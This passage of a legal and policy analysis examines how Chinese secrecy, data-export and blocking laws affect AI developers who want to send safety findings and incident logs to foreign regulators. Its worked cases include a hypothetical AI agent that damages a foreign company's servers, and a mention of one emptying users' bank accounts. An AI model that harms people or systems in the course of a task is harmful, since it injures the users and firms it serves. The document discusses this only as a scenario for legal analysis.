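Chinese legal experts had already suggested a graded system in May, at a roundtable that a Supreme People's Court journal summarised. Developers of basic open-source tools would only have to file a notice, more advanced technology would go through a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay in China or remain unreleased. If those models stayed in China, foreign testers could not examine them and would depend more on what the developers chose to tell them. The commerce ministry's proposal to extend the export catalogue followed in October.

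The United States has also moved to restrict AI findings. In December 2026 Reuters reported in Geo News (*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026) that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI research on breaking encryption at the request of the National Security Agency, the American code-breaking service. The agency was also considering whether to require security clearances for such work and to see significant findings first. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, confirmed the request but said it was unclear whether every company had complied. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work.

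In a joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said they had reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely on what to publish and when. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They did not mention a pause, and they argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The security expert Christopher Soghoian similarly told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math."

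As far as outsiders know, the American restrictions rest on requests and draft rules, whereas China already has secrecy provisions backed by criminal law. The episode also shows that a warning can be useful even if it leaves out the method behind it. After the American agency announced that important cryptographic protocols were weaker than believed, Google and Mozilla sped up their move to stronger encryption. But the announcement also made the price of bitcoin fall sharply.

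### Case 3: a state-backed laboratory that wants to publish

A laboratory might find that its unreleased model discovers software flaws unaided. If the work belongs to a classified project, the laboratory must review the paper before publication and remove everything secret, which may well include the finding itself. It could ask the body that classified the project to declassify it early, and Article 21 requires that body to do so if publication would no longer harm national security or interests. Few officials would be confident of that before the flaws were fixed. If the armed forces paid for the work, separate defence rules apply instead.

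If the project is unclassified, the laboratory has more freedom, but its managers must still decide whether the finding needs to be classified. They could easily conclude that it does, because cyber capability bears directly on defence and the model may be ahead of its foreign rivals. They would then have to hold the paper back while they classified the finding or asked a higher body to do so. To publish, they would have to argue that foreign companies have already announced the same capability and that the paper adds nothing an adversary could use.

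That argument is reasonable for a short paper that reports only the ability and perhaps an overall success rate. It is much weaker for a paper that includes the prompts, supporting software and training method, and the 2021 rule separately restricts publishing unrepaired flaws. The laboratory would do best to report each flaw to the product's maker, wait for the repair and then publish the general result. Even then, the laboratory's secrecy office could refuse permission, because the office's staff face much the same career risk as an official who sends a warning abroad.

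## Data export law and the category of important data

Most of what an AI developer knows about its own models is unclassified, so the developer deals with data export law far more often than with secrecy law. The State Council's *Regulation on Network Data Security Management* (2024), in force since January 2025, leaves state secrets and work secrets to the secrecy rules. For any other file, the developer must work out whether it contains personal information and whether it is important data. The newsletter Geopolitechs pointed out that if neither applies, the file may be sent abroad unless other rules, such as export controls or a confidentiality agreement, forbid it.

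### General, important and core data

Article 21 of the National People's Congress's Data Security Law creates two protected classes. Core data relate to national security, the lifelines of the economy, important aspects of people's livelihoods or major public interests. Important data are the next class down, and regions and ministries list them in catalogues. The State Council's regulation limits important data to data that concern a specific field, group or region, or that reach a certain precision and scale, and whose leak could pose a direct danger. All other data are general data, a term from the national standard on classifying data.

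A company that exports important data without a security assessment risks a fine of at least 100,000 yuan under Article 46 of the law, and regulators can also suspend its business or revoke its licences. The State Council's regulation refers to separate state rules for core data and sets out no procedure for exporting it.

A company that holds important data also has duties within China. It must put a member of its management team in charge of data security, send the authorities a risk assessment every year, and check the integrity and legal compliance of anyone it gives the data to. It must also use systems that meet a higher level of China's cybersecurity grading scheme, according to DLA Piper's *China's free trade zone negative lists* (2026). These duties give a developer good commercial reasons not to ask the authorities whether a file counts as important data.

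### How personal information leaves the country

Incident records are the kind of risk information most likely to contain personal information, which a company can export from China in three ways. The most demanding is to pass a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration of China. The company can instead sign the regulator's standard contract with the foreign recipient, or have a specialised agency certify that it protects personal information properly. The choice depends mainly on how many people the data concern. The regulator's *Provisions on Promoting and Regulating Cross-border Data Flows* (2024) set the current thresholds, which count everyone whose data the company has exported since 1 January of the current year.

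| What the company exports | Required procedure |
|---|---|
| Ordinary personal information on fewer than 100,000 people | None of the three |
| Ordinary personal information on 100,000 to 1 million people | Standard contract or certification |
| Sensitive personal information on fewer than 10,000 people | Standard contract or certification |
| Ordinary personal information on 1 million people or more | Security assessment |
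| Sensitive personal information on 10,000 people or more | Security assessment |
| Important data, in any amount | Security assessment |

Operators of critical information infrastructure, such as power grids, need an assessment before exporting any important data and, in most cases, any personal information. Sensitive information includes a person's health, religious beliefs, financial accounts and movements, which people routinely mention to chatbots.

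The 2024 thresholds are much looser than the previous ones. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Outbound Data Transfer Security Assessment Measures* (2022) required any company that handled the personal information of more than 1 million people to undergo an assessment before exporting any of it. The developer of almost any popular chatbot would therefore have needed an assessment to send even one user's log abroad. Such a company can now export ordinary personal information on up to 100,000 people a year without any of the three procedures, but it must still inform the people concerned, obtain their consent where the law requires it, and assess the effect on them.

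Some exemptions could help a company send a warning abroad. One allows it to export personal information in an emergency if this is truly necessary to protect someone's life, health or property. If an AI agent were emptying people's bank accounts, for example, the developer could send the account details abroad at once. But the exemption covers only personal information, not important data, and it protects natural persons, so damage to a company's servers might not qualify.

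Another exemption covers personal information that a company collected abroad, processed in China and sends back, as long as the processing added no Chinese personal information or important data. A Chinese developer with customers in Europe could return their records to Europe under this exemption. Data from academic cooperation are also exempt if they contain neither personal information nor important data, which helps a laboratory that shares test scores with a foreign university.

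The State Council's regulation kept the emergency exemption and added one for exports necessary to perform "statutory duties or obligations". It does not specify whether these include duties under foreign law. Chinese officials would probably accept only duties under Chinese law, so a company facing an order from a foreign regulator probably could not rely on the exemption. The regulation also lets treaties set their own conditions for exporting personal information, so a future agreement on AI incidents could set simpler ones.

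### The security assessment, step by step

A company first does its own risk assessment, which covers the purpose and necessity of the transfer, the sensitivity of the data, the recipient's ability to protect them, and the risk of a later leak. It then sends the assessment to the provincial cyberspace office with an application and the contract it intends to sign with the recipient. The provincial office has five working days to check that the papers are complete, and the national regulator has seven more to decide whether to accept the case.

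The regulator then has 45 working days for the assessment, and other ministries and specialist bodies may take part. That makes 57 working days in total, and the regulator can extend the period if the case is complicated. A company that disagrees with the result may ask the same regulator to reconsider within 15 working days, and the second decision is final. Approval lasts three years but covers only the stated purpose, method, scope and type of data.

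This timetable suits a company that sends similar records to its foreign office every month, but it is far too slow for a warning about an AI agent that is still causing damage. The 2022 measures contain no fast track for urgent cases. Beijing's data service centres have a "green channel" to the assessment, but the city's rules do not specify how fast it is.

The contract must restrict the recipient from passing the data to other organisations, so it may be hard to obtain from a foreign government, like the confidentiality agreement in secrecy law. It must also say what happens to the data when the storage period ends. The regulator examines the recipient country's data protection laws and cybersecurity environment, so the result could depend on China's relations with that country as well as on the file.

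The assessment lets a developer argue that a transfer would prevent an accident or an attack, because the regulator must consider whether the transfer is legitimate and necessary. But the rules for deciding whether data are important cover only the harm from a leak, not the harm from keeping foreign governments uninformed.

### When nobody has called the data important

Article 2 of the 2024 provisions could exempt a great deal of risk information from assessment. It says a company does not have to submit data for assessment as important data unless the authorities have told the company, or announced publicly, that the data are important. If no ministry or region has listed dangerous-capability findings as important data, a developer can argue that it may export such a finding without an assessment, provided the file contains no personal information.

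The State Council repeated this rule in Article 37 of its regulation, which outranks the regulator's own provisions, but worded it more narrowly. Article 37 covers a company that "identifies and declares" important data as the state requires and then hears nothing from the authorities. Article 29 requires companies to identify and declare this data. Regulators can fine a company that fails to do so 50,000 to 500,000 yuan, or up to 2 million yuan if it refuses to correct the breach or causes serious consequences.

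Lawyers could read Article 37 in two ways. On the generous reading, a company with a reasonable system for identifying important data may export whatever the authorities have not named. On the strict reading, it must first declare any file it thinks may be important. The difference matters most for alarming findings, because a careful developer would suspect they are important and could hardly claim to have overlooked them.

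A developer that declares a file to the authorities as important data is not guaranteed an answer. Article 29 requires the authorities to notify companies "promptly" once they have confirmed that data are important, but sets no deadline for deciding. Taken literally, the rule lets the developer export the file while it waits, but few companies would do so after telling officials in writing that the file might endanger national security.

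DLA Piper advised companies to be cautious about formally declaring that they hold important data, because if a regulator agrees, all the duties that come with that category apply. It also warned them not to wait passively, and suggested that they review their data internally first. This advice is reasonable for a retailer, but an AI developer that follows it will have no official decision to rely on if it needs to warn someone abroad.

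Officials may also notify a company privately, so outsiders cannot always tell which data the company is barred from exporting. Foreign governments have complained about this uncertainty. The European side asked for clearer boundaries on important data at the first China-EU dialogue on data flows, according to Geopolitechs (2024).

### The national standard and its table of harm

The main general guide to important data is GB/T 43697-2024, a recommended standard that took effect in October 2024 and on which regulators base their catalogues. MLex reported that guidelines for several industries, including software and IT services, already cover data related to AI security.

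CISTEC (2024), a Japanese centre for information on trade controls, translated the relevant parts and traced their history. Officials began work on a separate standard for identifying important data in April 2021. Three drafts appeared in 2022, but officials ended the project without approving any of them, and the guidance instead became Annex G of the broader standard.

The standard grades data by the interest that a leak or misuse would harm, and by how severe the harm would be.

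| Interest harmed | Especially serious harm | Serious harm | General harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security | Core | Core | Important |
| Economic operation | Core | Important | General |
| Social order | Core | Important | General |
| Public interest | Core | Important | General |
| Rights of organisations or individuals | General | General | General |

The standard is strictest on national security, where even the lowest degree of harm makes data important. Data whose leak would hurt only one company or its customers is general data, however severe the harm. Data about an AI agent deleting a firm's accounts would therefore normally be general, unless the firm's work mattered to the economy or the state. Under the standard, large-scale harm to individuals may also affect national security or the public interest.

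The result thus depends on whether an official describes the incident as a security matter or a commercial dispute. Officials can easily describe it as a security matter because the standard's list of national security concerns covers AI security, the ethical risks of science and technology, and the country's ability to manage emergencies.

### Annex G and risk information

Annex G lists 18 kinds of data to consider, four of which matter most for AI. The list is meant to be read with the grading table. But the annex ends by stating that data with any one of the listed features can count as important, which gives officials a reason not to assess how much harm a leak would do.

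Item f covers data that concern China's scientific and technological strength, affect its international competitiveness or relate to export-controlled items. Its examples include source code, key parameters, experimental data and test reports. Linklaters' *Guidelines on data classification and important data identification adopted* (2024) reads these examples as referring to the controlled items, so a test report on an uncontrolled model would not match them. If the ministries adopt their proposed additions to the export catalogue, this item will cover more evaluation results.

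An official could also rely on the wording on competitiveness, without any link to export controls. This argument is weak for a safety score, because a competitor learns little from the fact that a model refused 80 per cent of dangerous requests. It is stronger for a detailed evaluation that shows where the model outperforms its rivals and what it costs to run.

Findings about cyberattacks fit best under item h, which includes undisclosed attack methods, ways of making attack tools, and major vulnerabilities that are not yet public, if someone could use them against important targets. The full results of the laboratory in case 3 would probably qualify as important data until software makers had fixed the flaws. A statement of the model's ability without technical details would more likely be general data.

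Item n is unusually direct about biological risks. It covers data that someone could use to make biological weapons or commit bioterrorism, and it also mentions laboratory safety and basic research on drug-resistant microbes. Unlike item h, it does not require the information to be undisclosed, which weakens the defence that a model's answers only repeat published papers. A developer could still argue under the grading table that leaking information that is already widely available does no further harm.

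Item q is a catch-all for other data that may affect the security of any of a long list of fields. The list includes AI, which was not in a draft that leaked in March 2023, according to Linklaters. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "security" and "safety", so an official could apply the item to almost any serious finding about a dangerous model. Read sensibly, it covers data whose leak would make AI systems less safe, such as a working method for disabling a model's safeguards. A warning that the safeguards had failed would usually make AI systems safer, but the item's wording does not distinguish between the two.

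### What Beijing's list adds

The 2024 provisions allow free trade zones to draw up "negative lists" of data that need an assessment, contract or certification before export. Companies in a zone may export other data in the fields its list covers without any of these procedures. DLA Piper called the lists the clearest guidance so far on important data, because each entry combines a type of data with specific conditions. It also thought they might influence regulators elsewhere. Shanghai's list covers reinsurance, shipping, commerce and meteorology but not AI, so Beijing's is more useful to developers.

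Beijing published its first list in August 2024, for companies in its free trade zone. The lawyers Tan and Sun (2024) reported that, for AI training, the list raised the threshold for a security assessment from 10,000 people to 100,000 for text containing sensitive personal information, and to 50,000 for audio and images. Geopolitechs explained that American restrictions on advanced chips had led Chinese companies to consider sending training data abroad, training models on foreign computers and bringing the results home. The relaxation was meant to help them do this and was unrelated to accident reporting.

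In May 2026 Beijing extended its negative list system from the free trade zone to the whole city and from five industries to nine, according to the municipal government's *Cross-Border Data Transfer Negative List Measures Benefit Businesses Across Beijing* (2026). A developer registered anywhere in the city can now use it. The higher AI thresholds still apply only to model training, algorithm development and product testing. For other purposes, the limits remain 1 million people for ordinary personal information and 10,000 for sensitive information.

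The AI chapter of the Beijing Municipal Government's *中国（北京）自由贸易试验区、国家服务业扩大开放综合示范区数据出境管理清单（负面清单）（2025版）* contains two entries for important data. One covers high-value, sensitive research and design data that relate to the industry's competitiveness, such as source code, data on foundation models and "test data". The other covers audio, images and text, but largely repeats the legal definition of important data.

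"Test data" could easily include evaluation results, but the notes to the chapter suggest otherwise. They limit the chapter to exports of training data, defined as the samples that developers feed into a model. Evaluation results are not training samples, but neither is source code, which the list names as important. A developer could rely on the notes and a regulator on the examples, and the list has no rule for choosing between them.

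Other chapters show that Chinese regulators already treat some accident records as important data. The aviation chapter includes flight data and cockpit recordings from accidents. The chapter on self-driving cars includes data on security incidents, threats and hidden dangers in vehicles and the platforms that connect them. A Beijing company whose self-driving system had such an incident would therefore probably need an assessment before sending the record to a foreign safety agency. The AI chapter has no entry for incidents, but officials could easily copy one from these chapters.

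Beijing's management measures for the list (2026) also contain general criteria for unclassified data. Under these criteria, training data, source code, control programs and similar AI data are important if they may affect national security or the public interest. Data on technologies in the export catalogue are also important. The criteria list virus research and laboratory data under biosafety. They apply when the responsible ministry has not set its own criteria, so they could settle a case that the AI chapter leaves open.

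A company must file with its district before it can rely on the list, even if it believes its data are not on it. The district has ten working days to review the application, and the city departments then have another ten. Their answer is valid for three years. This four-week process is much quicker than a full security assessment, and it gives a developer a written answer, which the national rules do not. However, if the officials decide that the list does not apply to evaluation results, the developer will have to go back to the national rules.

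### Three files from cases 1 and 2

The private developer in case 1 might send the UK AI Security Institute a table of scores and a set of harmful outputs from its pathogen tests. In case 2, the foreign regulator might ask for a log of 200,000 user conversations.

| File | Most likely class | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Table of scores | General data | A link to export-controlled technology, or a broad reading of "test data" |
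| Harmful outputs | Important data, possibly core data | Evidence that the outputs add nothing to published knowledge |
| 200,000 conversations | General data containing personal information | The number of people, the share with sensitive details, and any attack methods in the log |

The table of scores is the easiest to export. A score showing that the model answered, say, 70 per cent of expert questions about growing viruses may embarrass the developer and worry governments, but it gives an attacker no instructions, so a leak would hardly be a direct danger. A regulator who wanted to stop the transfer would have to rely on competitiveness, or argue that terrorists could use the score to choose a model. That argument is more plausible if the model is already public, but then foreign testers could also discover the problem themselves.

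If the harmful outputs give real help with a dangerous virus, item n describes them almost exactly, and a leak could harm national security. Under the grading table, even general harm would make them important data, and serious harm would make them core data. The developer could argue that they are only important data, because the standard's definition of core data puts more weight on political security. But the law's broader wording covers data "related to national security", so an official could argue equally well that they are core data.

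The developer could argue that no one has notified it that the outputs are important data. This argument is legally defensible if the developer has declared the outputs, as the strict reading of the 2025 regulation requires. But officials would still have to accept that their delay in replying allowed a company to export instructions for a biological weapon. The developer could also still be prosecuted for supplying intelligence, an offence that applies whatever category the data falls into.

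An approved transfer would take months and would restrict further sharing by the institute. A more practical course is for the developer to send the scores with a description of the tests, and to offer the outputs separately once the regulator has assessed them. The institute could then run its own tests if it had access to the model. If the model were unreleased, the institute would have to rely on the developer's account of the most important part of the finding.

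### Personal information in the conversation log

The thresholds depend on the number of people, not conversations, so the company must first count the people in the log in case 2. If every conversation came from a different user in China, the log would concern 200,000 people, and the company would need a standard contract or certification even if the log contained no sensitive details. If 5 per cent of the users had mentioned their health, finances or religion, the log would contain sensitive information on 10,000 people, and the company would need a security assessment.

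If each user had held five conversations, the log would cover 40,000 people. If it contained no sensitive details, the company could export it without any of the three procedures, provided it had not already exported much other data that year. But if a quarter of those users had revealed sensitive details, the log would reach the threshold for sensitive data. Beijing's higher limits for AI would not help, because they apply to model training, algorithm development and product testing, not to answering an investigator.

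The log might also count as important data because of its size. Beijing's criteria include sensitive information on more than 100,000 people if it contains items such as bank details, registered accounts or medical records. Assuming each of the 200,000 users had one conversation, the log would meet this test only if more than half of them had revealed such information. Its content could qualify it more readily than its size, since a record of how the agent damaged the foreign servers may contain an undisclosed attack method or an unrepaired flaw and so fall under item h.

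Chinese officials may well know about the incident before the foreign regulator asks. Article 10 of the State Council's regulation requires a company to report any security defect it discovers in its service, within 24 hours if the defect harms national security or the public interest. The authorities could then notify the company that the log is important data, and the company could no longer base an argument on the lack of such a notice. The company also needs separate approval to answer the request if the foreign regulator counts as a law enforcement body.

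The company can avoid much of this by sending less. A record of the one session in which the agent caused the damage may concern only a few people and would normally contain too little personal information to trigger an assessment. If the user was a foreign customer and the company collected the data abroad, the exemption for returning data may also apply. Removing names from the full log is less reliable, because users often identify themselves in conversation and only properly anonymised information stops being personal. From the single session, the investigator could establish what the agent did to the servers, but not whether it had behaved the same way with other users.

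## The ban on giving data to foreign authorities without approval

Article 36 of the Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, restricts data according to who receives it, whereas data export law restricts it mainly according to what it contains. In the National People's Congress's English text, the article makes China's "competent authorities" responsible for handling data requests from foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies, under treaties or on the basis of equality and reciprocity. Its blocking rule prohibits giving such bodies any data stored in China without those authorities' approval. There is no exception for harmless data, so a table of test scores needs approval as much as a list of software flaws does.

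Three other laws contain similar bans for particular kinds of information. Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, covers personal information stored in China. Article 4 of the International Criminal Judicial Assistance Law of 2018 forbids people in China from giving foreign countries evidence or "assistance" in criminal matters without approval, and this ban could cover testimony as well as files. Article 177 of the Securities Law requires official consent before anyone sends documents on securities business abroad, although a later agreement with American regulators created a way to share audit papers. The securities rule would matter if the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) suspected a listed Chinese AI company of hiding an accident from investors.

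### Data that nobody asked for

Earlier drafts of Article 36, including the second draft from April 2021, applied only when a foreign authority had requested data. Zhou, Li and Chen (2021) pointed out in *How would the Data Security Law Impact Cross-Border Compliance Investigations and Litigations?* that the final text, adopted that June, dropped this condition. They concluded that a company also needs approval to volunteer data, and thought this applied even to financial filings with the SEC. Chinese companies listed in New York have nevertheless kept filing their annual reports, which suggests that officials do not apply the ban that widely.

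A developer that sends an unsolicited warning to a foreign police force should assume that the ban in Article 36 applies, because the legislature removed draft wording that limited the ban to requested data. Some lawyers still describe the rule as covering only requested data. Chen (2025), in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*, summarised it as a ban on providing data "as requested". A company could support this reading by pointing to the article's first sentence, which concerns only requests.

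### Penalties and the approval route

A company that breaks the rule receives a warning and may be fined 100,000 to 1 million yuan under Article 48. If the consequences are serious, the fine rises to between 1 million and 5 million yuan, and the authorities may suspend the business or revoke its licences. Managers and other staff directly responsible face fines of up to 500,000 yuan. Zhou and colleagues thought these could include the data protection officer, the head of legal or compliance, and whoever made the final decision to send the data. The maximum company fine is half the maximum for exporting important data without an assessment. However, if the data include personal information, the Personal Information Protection Law allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of the previous year's turnover in serious cases.

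The approval route is much less clear than the penalties. Article 36 does not name the approving authority, prescribe a form or set a deadline. When the law was new, Jones Day (2021) expected the government to issue more detailed rules. Zhou and colleagues advised companies to prepare an application by removing sensitive data, limiting the rest to what was necessary and checking that disclosure would not harm national security or anyone's legitimate interests. This advice is sensible, but a developer following it would still not know which office to send the application to.

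There are also no reliable figures on how long approval takes. The closest comparison is the Hague Evidence Convention, under which China's justice ministry handles requests from foreign courts for evidence in civil cases. Those requests often take many months. An AI safety institute could not use that route, because it is not a court.

### The 2026 blocking regulation

In April 2026 the State Council added a broader blocking rule, the Regulations on Countering Improper Extraterritorial Jurisdiction (Decree 835). Under Article 6, as translated in Geopolitechs' *China Unveils New Rules to Crack Down on “Malicious Entities”*, the justice ministry and other departments decide whether a foreign measure is improper. They consider international law, the foreign state's connection to the conduct in question, and the harm to China or its companies. Once the ministry announces that a measure is improper,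 nobody may carry it out or help others do so. The ministry can also issue prohibition orders to individual companies. A company that violates an order may be fined, excluded from government procurement and barred from sending data abroad.

The commerce ministry (MOFCOM) already had narrower blocking rules from 2021. They apply when a foreign law improperly restricts Chinese companies' dealings with third countries, as some American sanctions do. They would not normally cover a foreign regulator's demand for incident logs.

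The justice ministry has used Decree 835 twice, both times against European Commission investigations into foreign subsidies. The first case, in May 2026, concerned Nuctech, a maker of security scanners. The second, in August, concerned the retailer JD.com, which was trying to buy the German chain Ceconomy, according to Xinhua's *China says EU's probe into e-commerce giant JD.com unlawful* (2026). The law firm CMS, in *State Council Decree 835*, read the second announcement as a limit on the flow of information from China, not an attempt to stop the investigation. The announcement does not specify which requests it covers, so a supplier or customer of JD.com could also break the ban by answering a request from the Commission.

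A Chinese company that has to comply with a blocked measure can ask the justice ministry for an exemption. White & Case's *China issues new countering improper extraterritorial jurisdiction regulations* describes these exemptions as limited in scope and decided case by case. CMS found no public precedent for how the ministry would handle an application, and no prohibition orders so far.

Neither case involved AI, but the same reasoning could apply to an AI regulator. Linklaters warned in Conventus Law that other foreign regulators risk countermeasures if they demand data in China without a genuine connection to the conduct they are investigating. According to USCBC's *Beijing Expands Anti-Long-Arm Jurisdiction Toolkit*, official commentary suggests that Decree 835 covers compelled data disclosures and subpoenas from the US Congress. A developer that volunteers a warning is not carrying out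 a foreign measure, so the decree should not affect it, though Article 36 of the Data Security Law still could.

### How European courts have treated the ban

The Nuctech dispute began in April 2024, when Commission inspectors visited the company's offices in Poland and the Netherlands and asked for employees' mailboxes, which were on the parent company's servers in China. Nuctech's European subsidiaries argued that handing them over would break several Chinese laws, including Article 36, and asked the EU's General Court to suspend the demand.

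The president of the General Court refused the subsidiaries' request in *Nuctech Warsaw Company Limited and Nuctech Netherlands v Commission* (2024). He found that they had not explained why they could not open the mailboxes from laptops in Europe. They also had not shown that they had sought Chinese authorisation or suggested another lawful way to provide the information. He added that EU law, not Chinese law, determined whether the demand was valid.

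The Court of Justice also refused to intervene in March 2025, according to Simmons & Simmons' *FSR and Nuctech* (2026). It treated possible Chinese fines as financial damage and considered the risk of heavier penalties too uncertain. Both rulings were interim, and the main case was still pending in June 2026. At a hearing in April 2026, Nuctech told the judges that it had handed over digital information "under duress", according to MLex's *EU court questions Nuctech’s ‘accessibility’ of Chinese information in FSR raid*. The justice ministry made its first announcement under Decree 835 a month later.

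Mei (2026), in *China's Countering Improper Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulation Blocked EU's Extraterritorial Data Acquisition*, explained that the conflict arises because the EU bases jurisdiction on who controls the data, while China bases it on where the data are stored. Both legal systems hold a company to its duties even when another state forbids it to comply. An AI developer with a European office and Chinese servers could therefore face penalties from both sides for the same file.

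### Is an AI safety institute a law enforcement body?

The Data Security Law does not define "law enforcement body". The Chinese term for law enforcement, *zhifa*, is broader than the English one. *“法律战”旋涡中的执法跨境调取数据*, by the legal scholar Hong Yanqing (2021), treats cross-border law enforcement requests as including administrative enforcement as well as criminal justice. A regulator that investigates and fines companies therefore almost certainly counts, even if it has no police powers.

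Zhou and colleagues thought the ban's literal wording could cover any part of the American executive branch. But both their examples, the Justice Department and the SEC, investigate and punish people. If every government office counted, the words "judicial or law enforcement" would do little to limit the ban. If the legislature had wanted to cover all foreign recipients, it could have written "any organisation or person outside China", as it did in the offence of supplying intelligence.

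On this narrower reading, Britain's AI Security Institute falls outside Article 36 because it cannot fine or prosecute anyone. The best counter-argument is that it works with the Home Office on criminal misuse.

The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of a standards agency in the Commerce Department. It tests models and works with developers largely through voluntary agreements. Like the British institute, it cannot fine developers, so the legal argument is about as strong. The political risk is greater, because another bureau of the same department enforces American export controls against Chinese technology companies. A Chinese developer might reasonably fear that a report on its most capable model would help that bureau.

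The EU AI Office is much more likely to count as a law enforcement body. It is part of the European Commission and supervises providers of general-purpose AI models. It can demand documents and evaluate models, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Whether Article 36 applies depends on the type of body that receives the data, not the purpose of the exchange. This weakens the case a developer could argue that a scientific exchange with the office is not enforcement.

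### Data stored abroad and conclusions without data

Article 36 applies only to data stored in China. According to Zhou and colleagues, it generally does not cover data that a company generates in China but collects and stores directly abroad. A Chinese developer that serves European customers from servers in Frankfurt could therefore give a German regulator the logs on those servers, unless another rule protects them.

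Moving the records abroad after an incident is less likely to work. Zhou and colleagues thought a Chinese company would still need approval to give the data to a foreign authority, even if the data had already left China. Sending the data through a foreign subsidiary would not avoid this requirement if the Chinese company knew of the plan and assisted. They considered the law unclear when the subsidiary acts entirely alone. Article 2 of the law also allows Chinese authorities to pursue people who handle data abroad in ways that harm China's national security or public interest.

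A developer might instead tell a foreign authority its conclusion and keep the underlying data in China. The law covers only recorded information, so a spoken warning is arguably not data. A phone call is therefore legally safer than an email, which the sender's server in China would normally store. Officials could still see the call as a way of evading the rule. Calling would not help in a criminal investigation, because the 2018 law bans giving "assistance" as well as evidence. A spoken or written warning could also still be prosecuted as supplying intelligence.

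### Foreign duties to report AI incidents

European and American laws now require some AI developers to report serious incidents to the authorities. A company subject to these laws and to Article 36 may have only days to report abroad, without knowing when Chinese officials will give permission.

| Law | Developers covered | Deadline for reporting | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Without undue delay | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
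| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, an appropriate authority |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developers above the same training threshold with annual revenue over $500 million | 72 hours | State authorities |

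The EU's voluntary code of practice gives more precise deadlines. Signatories agree to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, serious cybersecurity breaches within five, deaths within ten and other serious harm within 15. No Chinese company was on the list of signatories the Commission published in August 2025. But the duty in Article 55 also binds companies that have not signed, wherever they are based, if they offer a covered model in the EU. The act has a separate reporting duty for high-risk systems, such as some medical devices, generally with a 15-day limit.

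Whether a Chinese developer is covered depends largely on how much computation it used to train its model. A common way to estimate this is to multiply the number of active parameters by the number of training tokens (the pieces of text the model learns from) and by six. DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report on its V3 model gives 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens. That makes about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. The European Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk even if it is below the EU threshold.

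Chinese developers have since trained larger models, and some may well have passed the EU threshold. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent easily meet New York's revenue test, but Chinese companies often don't publish enough about their training for outsiders to check whether their models meet the 10²⁶ threshold, so it is hard to name a Chinese developer that the American laws certainly cover. The European duty is more likely to apply, and the body that receives information under it is also the recipient most clearly covered by Article 36.

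The first report may cause less trouble than any follow-up questions, because California requires only the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. A company can write this without attaching any logs, though the report itself is still a record. The recipient also matters. The report goes to California's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates disaster response, but the state's attorney general, who enforces SB 53, may well see it.

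EU law partly solves the storage problem. Providers from outside the EU must generally appoint a representative there, who keeps a copy of the model's technical documentation for the AI Office. Once that copy is lawfully in Europe, the representative can hand it over without taking anything from a Chinese server. But the documentation wouldn't cover a later accident, so the AI Office would still need the incident logs.

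### What European regulators obtained from DeepSeek

In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority asked the two companies behind DeepSeek's chatbot what personal data they collected, where the data came from, and whether they stored it in China. The companies answered that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The authority called the reply completely insufficient and ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data. Ireland's regulator also asked DeepSeek for information, and authorities in several other countries opened inquiries.

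Berlin's data protection commissioner went further in May 2025, when she asked DeepSeek to meet the EU's conditions for sending German users' data to China, stop the transfers, or withdraw its apps from German app stores. DeepSeek did not comply, and in June she reported the apps to Apple and Google as illegal content. She said the company had not given convincing evidence that German users' data had protection in China equivalent to the EU's.

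DeepSeek was more cooperative with Italy's competition authority, which was investigating whether the company adequately warned users that its chatbot could invent facts. DeepSeek offered commitments to improve its warnings, and the authority accepted them and closed the case around the start of 2026. The case concerned what DeepSeek told its customers, so the company could satisfy the authority without giving it access to servers in China.

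These cases provide little evidence about Article 36 itself. DeepSeek reportedly told the Italian data regulator that European law did not apply, not that Chinese law prevented it from replying. A company with no European office also has less to lose by refusing than Nuctech did. The inquiries do suggest that a European regulator can restrict a Chinese chatbot more easily than it can obtain records from the developer.

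### Applying the ban to cases 1 and 2

In case 1, the lack of a request for the pathogen report does not help the private developer under Article 36. The developer's defence is that the UK AI Security Institute is not a law enforcement body. This is a good argument, and the developer could strengthen it by sending the report to a named research team and asking for a written promise not to pass it to police or prosecutors. The institute might refuse, since the police may need evidence that a model helps people grow dangerous viruses.

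If Chinese officials rejected the developer's argument, the ordinary fine would be no more than 1 million yuan, which a large company could easily afford. The risks under the rules on important data and intelligence are more serious. Official approval would remove the Article 36 risk, but to apply for it the developer would have to find the right office and disclose the finding to it. A developer that wanted to warn the institute quickly would probably rely on the institute's research status instead.

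In case 2, the foreign regulator has power over the company and wants logs stored in China, so Article 36 almost certainly applies. Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law applies too, because the logs contain users' conversations. Sending only the session in which the AI agent caused the damage may avoid a security assessment, but the company still needs approval to give it to the regulator.

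The company's best course is to apply for approval at once and ask the foreign regulator to send its request through the Chinese authorities as well. Meanwhile, it can hand over any relevant records it already stores abroad. Applying has some value even if Chinese officials never answer, because the General Court counted it against Nuctech's subsidiaries that they hadn't tried to obtain authorisation. But an application doesn't suspend the regulator's deadline, and the Chinese justice ministry could still declare the regulator's demand improper under Decree 835.

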